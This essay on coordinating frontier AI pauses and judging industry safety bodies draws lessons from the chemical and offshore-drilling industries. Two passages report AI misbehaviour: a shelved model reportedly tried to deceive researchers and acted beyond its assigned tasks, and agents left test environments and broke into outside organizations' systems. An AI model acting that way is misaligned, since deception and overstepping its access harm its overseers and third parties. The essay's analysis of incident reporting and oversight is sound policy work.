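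The scheme works worst for open-weight models, because developers can't recall them. Alaga and Schuett would bar participants from releasing frontier models with open weights. They also played down the worry that an American pause would help China, partly because they thought Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models. That argument is much weaker now that American companies run products on Chinese models.

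Antitrust law is another obstacle to agreeing on a pause. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement between competitors.

Support in principle for pausing has been a poor predictor of whether developers pause. In a survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 percent of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities in their models. Tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter asking every developer to pause large training runs for six months, but according to Felstead, none did.

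### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause alone

Anthropic promised in its original safety policy to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The company dropped that promise on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason, given in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others went on, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The policy concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

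Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in an accompanying post. Its tests had not produced the clear warnings it had hoped to show governments and competitors. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. The US government had also moved slowly, and the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Like Anthropic, Barrett and Dannenberg's players did not know where the threshold was.

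Anthropic still promises to delay in two narrower cases. The first is if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is if it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that case, and it has not yet matched them. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive, which is the most likely situation and the one where a pause would be hardest.

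A conditional promise is more honest than an unconditional one that a company would break. But when one company replaces an unconditional promise with a conditional one, it can affect whether the others pause. Suppose five developers are willing to pause once zero, one, two, three and four others have done so. The first developer pauses, then the second, and so on until all five have stopped. If the first developer decides to wait for another to pause, none of them will, even though the other four have kept the same conditions. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described chains like this in 1978.

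All five would still accept a joint pause. If they had filed their conditions with a registry like Mengesha's, its staff could tell them so, and they could stop at the same moment. A registry would not help with a developer that preferred to continue whatever the others did. Each developer would also need a way to see that the others had stopped.

In June, Anthropic said publicly that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner", as Felstead reports. It wanted several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and to agree on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would judge. Nobody had yet negotiated such an agreement.

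### The employees' statement and a shelved model

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it had 1,224 signatories and the endorsement of OpenAI and Anthropic. A week later, US congressman Gottheimer put the number of signatories above 1,300 in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition* (2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

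The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research if that became necessary, but they did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows how much they disagreed about the next step. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to reacting in a panic. The statement is good evidence that people inside rival companies want the option to slow down, but it does little to show that they would agree on when to use it.

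Companies then showed that they could sometimes slow down alone. In August, OpenAI paused parts of its work on the Astra model because of concerns about hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic did not follow, arguing that its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Both companies may have been right about their own models, but no common body could check whether they were.

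On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks (cited in Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

This decision counts against the claim that competition makes any unilateral restraint impossible. OpenAI held back a model it had planned to launch in October, though no law or agreement required it to. But the delay was a fairly small sacrifice. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its customers did not wait long for an improvement. Holding back every new model for a year while a rival moved ahead would be far harder. OpenAI also carried out only part of Alaga and Schuett's second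 step, since it continued to develop similar models, and no public rule required other developers to check theirs for the same faults.

### The escaped agents and Europe's response

During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had left their test environments and broken into outside organizations' systems. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's broke into those of three organizations. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called such behaviour "a warning shot to us all".

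The European Commission's AI Office asked both companies for more information in October. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By early December the Commission was still assessing their replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that formal proceedings might open that month or in January. The AI Act's research exemption may cover both incidents, but Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could still treat them as failures to assess risk.

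The inquiries could discourage other companies from being open. OpenAI and Anthropic told the public what had happened and may now face fines, whereas a developer that hid a similar incident would face nothing unless someone found out. A country that reports an outbreak is in a similar position. But the Commission can't ignore break-ins just because the companies admitted them, especially if the admissions were incomplete. A sensible compromise would be to follow the FAA's approach to pilots and be lenient only with companies that report quickly and fully.

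### Who would tell whom, and when

Suppose engineers at developer A discover at 9 a.m. on a Monday that an AI agent has left a test environment and entered two outside organizations' systems. Nobody is hurt. The contractor that built the environment also supplies developers B and C. The deadlines for the standing body are proposals, and "GAP" marks each step that no public agreement or law clearly covers.

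| Time after discovery | With a standing body | Under present arrangements | Covered now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | A stops the agent and preserves its records under a common procedure | A follows its own procedure | **GAP** |
| 2 hours | A tells the two organizations and the body's duty officer | A decides when to tell them | **GAP** |
| 4 hours | The duty officer warns B and C about the test environment, without naming A | Frontier Model Forum members can warn each other, but their agreement is secret | **GAP**: no public deadline, and nothing for nonmembers |
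| 12 hours | B and C report whether they have stopped using the environment and found similar break-ins | Each decides what to do and whether to tell anyone | **GAP** |
| 24 hours | The body alerts government contacts in several countries | California requires notice this fast only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | **GAP** in this case |
| 5 days | A sends a first written report to the body and regulators | The EU's code of practice sets this deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | Partly: the research exemption is in dispute |
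| 15 days | Outside investigators give members their early findings | A may invite an investigator; California's ordinary reporting deadline covers few incidents without injuries | **GAP** |
| 30 days | An independent panel says whether the fix is good enough to resume testing | Each company resumes when it chooses | **GAP** |

The organizations whose systems the agent entered are told early because they can still limit the damage. B and C need to be told soon afterwards, since they may be running the same faulty environment. This is a realistic concern because, in Anthropic's case, one outside partner had built all the tests that went wrong.

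The longer a warning takes, the more likely it is to arrive after the next accident, and a few days can matter a great deal. For example, if four other developers use the environment and each has a 2 percent chance per day (an invented figure) of a similar accident, the chance of at least one more is about 8 percent in a day and 70 percent in 15 days.

Outsiders can already investigate an incident if the company agrees. METR carried out a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident. A standing agreement would settle investigators' access in advance, so a company could not refuse or spend weeks negotiating after a more embarrassing accident.

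The 12-hour step also needs care, because a joint agreement to stop work is legally riskier than a warning. The duty officer could pass on the facts and let B and C decide separately whether to stop using the environment. They would still have to report what they had done, which would show whether either company had ignored the warning.

Keeping one duty officer available at all times takes about five people. Even at $1 million each, they would cost $5 million a year, which is more than the Frontier Model Forum's whole revenue but very little for its members. The body could start by running exercises, before it had any power to order a pause. Its staff might call every member late on a Sunday, describe an imaginary escape, and record how long it took to reach someone with the authority to shut down a model.

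## How to tell whether an industry safety body works

Timing how long each member takes to answer a late-night call gives outsiders a number they can compare from year to year. Few industry safety bodies publish anything as useful. They usually publish their members' safety record, which may improve for reasons unrelated to the body. The chemical industry offers unusually good evidence on how to separate a body's effect from other causes. Since 1987, larger American plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not they belong to the industry's safety programme, so members can be compared with non-members.

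### Responsible Care

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. Members ratified it in October 1989.

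King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose by how much and could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone for breaking the codes.

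### Members compared with nonmembers

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. In 1990, 130 of the firms were members. The researchers used data from the Environmental Protection Agency's Toxic Release Inventory and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol.

Large plants emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. For each year and each branch of the industry, King and Lenox therefore estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit:

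predicted emissions = *a* + *b*<sub>1</sub> × size + *b*<sub>2</sub> × size<sup>2</sup>

Size means the number of employees. They subtracted the predicted emissions from each plant's actual emissions, averaged the differences across each firm's plants, and tracked how that average changed each year.

Firms in the programme were dirtier than comparable firms and then improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was not significant in a stricter model that allowed for lasting differences between firms, so King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. There was no evidence in either model that it helped.

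Yet the industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. An association that published only its members' trend could have presented this as a success. But comparing members with nonmembers shows that nonmembers improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their old pace.

### Dealing with self-selection

Comparing members with nonmembers can mislead because firms choose whether to join. If firms with persistent pollution problems join to get help, a useful programme may look ineffective. A programme with no effect may also appear to work if the firms that join were about to clean up anyway.

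Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, looked for an instrumental variable, meaning something that made a plant's owner more likely to join but had no direct effect on that plant's pollution. If local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey persuades Dow to join, for example, Dow's plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. Researchers can use differences in membership that arise this way to estimate the effect of membership itself on pollution.

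The method assumes that Dow does not take the cleaner technology it installs in New Jersey and use it in Louisiana. If Dow did, the method would wrongly count the resulting improvement as an effect of Responsible Care. This error would make the programme look more effective than it was, so it can't explain a finding that the programme failed.

An early version of the analysis covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no significant effect. The 95 percent range for members' pollution per employee ran from 2 percent lower to 12 percent higher than that of similar nonmembers. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution across the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so an increase of that size would cancel roughly four years of progress. Because the estimate changed so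 much between versions, the safer conclusion is that Responsible Care did not noticeably reduce pollution in those years and may have increased it.

The same two economists found a different result for accidents than for pollution. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 percent, although another method put the benefit at only 0.66 per 100 plants. The results likely differ because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on neighbours. An AI safety body might similarly do more to reduce accidents than misuse.

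### Why weak programmes attract poor performers

A company with a bad record has the most to gain from a respectable label. If a safety body admits anyone who pays and signs, it will tend to attract companies that want to deflect criticism, a problem known as adverse selection. King and Lenox found this pattern in Responsible Care's membership, though they could not tell how many heavy polluters had joined to deflect criticism and how many to get advice.

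Companies can also free-ride after they join. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that a few large companies such as DuPont had made real efforts, while many others did almost nothing (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Those other companies still benefit from the reputation that DuPont's efforts help build. Outsiders make this easier when they treat membership as proof of good conduct and stop checking individual members.

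The label did have value. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King measured how an accident at one chemical company affected the share prices of others. Before Bhopal, a typical accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the drop was about 1.1 percent, and afterwards it was negligible. The drop shrank because accidents at member firms did less damage to the industry. Nonmembers benefited as much as members, so a firm could get this advantage without joining.

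The evidence on accidents may have given investors good reason to worry less. But the industry's reputation recovered in years when the programme was not measurably reducing pollution, so a better reputation is poor evidence of better conduct. A better reputation can even weaken other protections. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned government safety inspections than nonmembers, and possibly more lenient ones. If an AI body's members likewise received fewer government tests, the public could lose more than it gained.

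### What outside certification changed

In 2002 the association announced that members would need certification from independent auditors. By then, laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988, so membership meant little more than obeying the law. Certification started in 2005, and every member had to complete an audit by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* that the auditors check whether a company has a system for managing safety and the environment. The auditors do not require any particular level of emissions.

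*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change in nonmembers'. On average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 plants. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but the results are a warning to AI companies that plan to have auditors certify their procedures without testing their models.

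King later became more hopeful. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that the industry had at first resisted his findings but then changed the programme's leadership, added outside verification and designed a way to discipline members. He thought these changes had helped, but later studies of certification do not support his view on emissions or accidents.

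### The industry's reply

Terry Yosie, who ran the programme in 2002, answered the critics by pointing to the new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside checks. Today the association relies more on results. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) claims that members are three times safer than the chemical industry as a whole. Its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports that serious process accidents, such as fires and leaks, have fallen by 24 percent since 2017 and that auditors have made more than 2,000 visits since 2004.

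These figures are encouraging, and they include a comparison with the wider industry. But the association doesn't describe any adjustment for the size of the companies, what they make or which ones choose to join. Large firms with professional safety departments might have had fewer injuries than the rest of the industry even without the programme.

The choice of headline also matters. In June 2025, the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Companies Achieve Trifecta of Record Safety Performance* (2025) reported records in worker safety, process safety and transport, with transport incidents down 35 percent since 2017. A year later, the reported reduction was 26 percent, and the headline mentioned only employee safety. For every 100 incidents in 2017, that means 65 in the first report and 74 in the second, an increase of about 14 percent. The association may have revised its data,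 and it did publish the worse figure, but someone who read only the headlines would have missed it.

### Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

BP had already shown how misleading a good injury rate can be. It reported that its injuries and spills had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999. During those years, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and a corroded pipeline in Alaska leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil. On 20 April 2010, a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. The presidential commission that investigated the blowout concluded that BP had concentrated on protecting individual workers, for example from falls, and neglected the processes that could cause a disaster (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), *Changing Business as Usual*).

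The commission wanted the industry to supplement government oversight by policing itself through a body like INPO, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The commission did not want this body to be run by the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association and main lobbyist. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports that the commission thought API's other work compromised its role in setting standards. API objected that the commission was "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident" (Van Ryan (2011), *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*).

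The industry formed the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, and API administers it (Winter (2022), *Safety first, safety always*). Five years later, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, still called for an independent body with no advocacy role. It suggested separating the Center from API and requiring every company that works offshore to join (National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016)). The Center's director replied that the Center had already started several of the recommended programmes and that nonmembers could use its tools too (Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016)).

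In 2023 the National Academies counted the Center's creation among the improvements since the disaster. Their report found that offshore work had become safer but found "little evidence" that companies were working together on safety culture, according to Safety+Health. The specialist blog Bud's Offshore Energy credits the Center with strengthening companies' safety systems and spreading good practice but criticizes its data. The Center's reports included 3 of the 12 occupational deaths that the blog found in government records for 2020 to 2024. Where the operator was named or described, most of the missing deaths happened at nonmembers' facilities, so the Center did not necessarily hide them. But one worker died in 2024 during an operation for a member, and the Center reported no deaths for that year.

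### A checklist

Six warning signs recur in these cases. None proves that a body is useless, because some have innocent explanations. INPO, for instance, went decades without suspending a member and relied on milder pressure. A lack of expulsions is more worrying when milder penalties are missing too. A perfect pass rate may mean that the members are excellent or that the test is easy. To find out which, outsiders can apply the same standard to nonmembers, or plant faults and see whether the inspectors catch them.

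| Warning sign | Evidence to ask for | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison with nonmembers | The same measures for both groups, starting before the body opened and adjusted for who joins | Occasional scores, but no good before-and-after comparison |
| No expulsions | Yearly counts of warnings, suspensions and expulsions, with reasons | The Frontier Model Forum has announced none; the planned authority has not set out its penalties |
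| Secret results | Results for each company, or an outsider's check of a random sample | The Forum gives no count of warnings or fixes |
| Lobbying and safety under one roof | A separate board, budget and staff, and a ban on lobbying | Most of the Forum's directors work on policy for member companies |
| Measures chosen by members | Measures that outsiders choose in advance and keep for several years | Under the White House accord, each company sets its own minimum standards |
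| Standards no member fails | Pass rates for members and nonmembers, and results from planted faults | No common standard in force, so no pass rates |

Lobbying and safety work can easily mix. When Charlotte Bertrand of the American Chemistry Council testified to a congressional committee, she cited Responsible Care near the start as proof of members' commitment to health and safety. That is fair for a trade association to do, but one that uses its safety programme to influence Congress has a reason not to publish the programme's failures.

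The planned AI authority could avoid four of the warning signs through its charter. Avoiding the other two, a missing comparison and a standard that nobody fails, will require data.

### Did AI developers keep their earlier promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies that had accepted eight commitments drawn up by the Biden administration in 2023. The study used a detailed scoring guide based on the commitments and gave credit only for what companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

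A company that scores zero on security may still protect its models well and prefer not to describe how. But the zero does mean that outsiders can't tell whether the company kept its promise, which is also the problem with the Forum's secret agreement. A confidential inspection with a published verdict would solve it.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 asked each company to publish a framework for managing severe risks. Twenty companies eventually signed, and in 2025 METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Lily Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded those 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, many drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries (*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best parts of all 12 frameworks would have scored only 52 percent.

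Sixty percent of signatories had produced the document they promised, but none scored very well on its contents. A high score would still not show that staff follow the framework, just as having plenty of documents did not show that Responsible Care's members followed them. Graders also differ on what makes a good framework, and a company might reasonably reject some of the 65 criteria.

Companies can also improve their record by changing their promises. A reviewer who checked only Anthropic's current policy, for example, would find no broken promise to pause unilaterally. Evaluators should keep the original text, record every change, and report separately on promises that companies kept, broke and withdrew.

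None of these studies can show whether the promises changed anything. Wang and colleagues scored signatories but had no comparable scores from before 2023 or from companies that never signed. OpenAI might have done most of the same things without the promises. A comparison would also be much harder than in the chemical industry, where researchers disagreed about the size of the effect even with thousands of plants to study. Because there are only about five frontier developers, one unusual company could change the result.

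A new body could avoid part of this problem by comparing models and projects instead of companies. For example, it could randomly choose which of each member's internal projects receive a deep outside audit first. If staff fixed serious faults sooner in those projects than in the others over the next six months, the audits would be the likely reason. But staff might copy the improvements to other projects, which would make the audits look less effective than they were.

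### What to measure before the body opens

The time to collect a baseline is short, because the White House accord's first deadlines are weeks away and the planned authority may open soon after. An independent evaluator should gather the following from members and nonmembers alike, for at least the preceding year where records exist:

- how many days each company took to fix serious faults that outsiders reported
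- how often each public model helped with a fixed set of disguised harmful requests
- how many major releases had outside testing, and how long the testers had
- what share of the activity of its internal AI agents each company monitored
- how many incidents and near misses occurred, under one written definition
- how many of its auditors' recommendations each company carried out

Some of this testing can wait, because testers can run old open-weight models at any time as long as someone keeps a copy. But developers eventually retire closed models, so they should agree to keep several available for testing. Even if nonmembers refuse to supply internal records, anyone can, without their permission, test their public models and measure how quickly they release public fixes.

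The evaluator should publish the definitions and the planned analysis before seeing any results. Otherwise, if the incident count rises, the body can claim success by pointing to faster repairs instead.

### Why the absence of catastrophe proves little

Whether a disaster happens is a poor test of a safety body. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe each year, and a new body cuts it to 1 percent, which would be a huge achievement. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise only from 82 percent to 90 percent, so ten such years would be weak evidence that the body worked. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the annual risk was below 2 percent would take about 150 years without a catastrophe, and the technology would change within a year. A single disaster would not prove failure either, since even with an effective body there would be about a 10 percent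 chance of one in the first decade.

King and Lenox chose to study emissions rather than accidents partly for this reason. Researchers could later study chemical accidents only because there were so many plants. The estimates above imply about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme, or roughly 130 a year among 3,000 plants. At that rate, five plants would have one accident every four or five years.

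Near misses are more common than accidents, but counts of them are hard to interpret because a company that becomes more honest will report more of them. Testers can correct for this by staging harmless incidents, with the consent of a few senior people, and checking how many the company's staff detect and report. Say staff report 6 of 10 staged incidents in the first year and 9 of 10 in the second, while reports of real incidents rise from 30 to 36. The best estimate is that the number of real incidents fell from 50 to 40. Ten staged incidents a year are too few for a precise estimate, and staged incidents must resemble real ones closely enough that staff treat them the same way.
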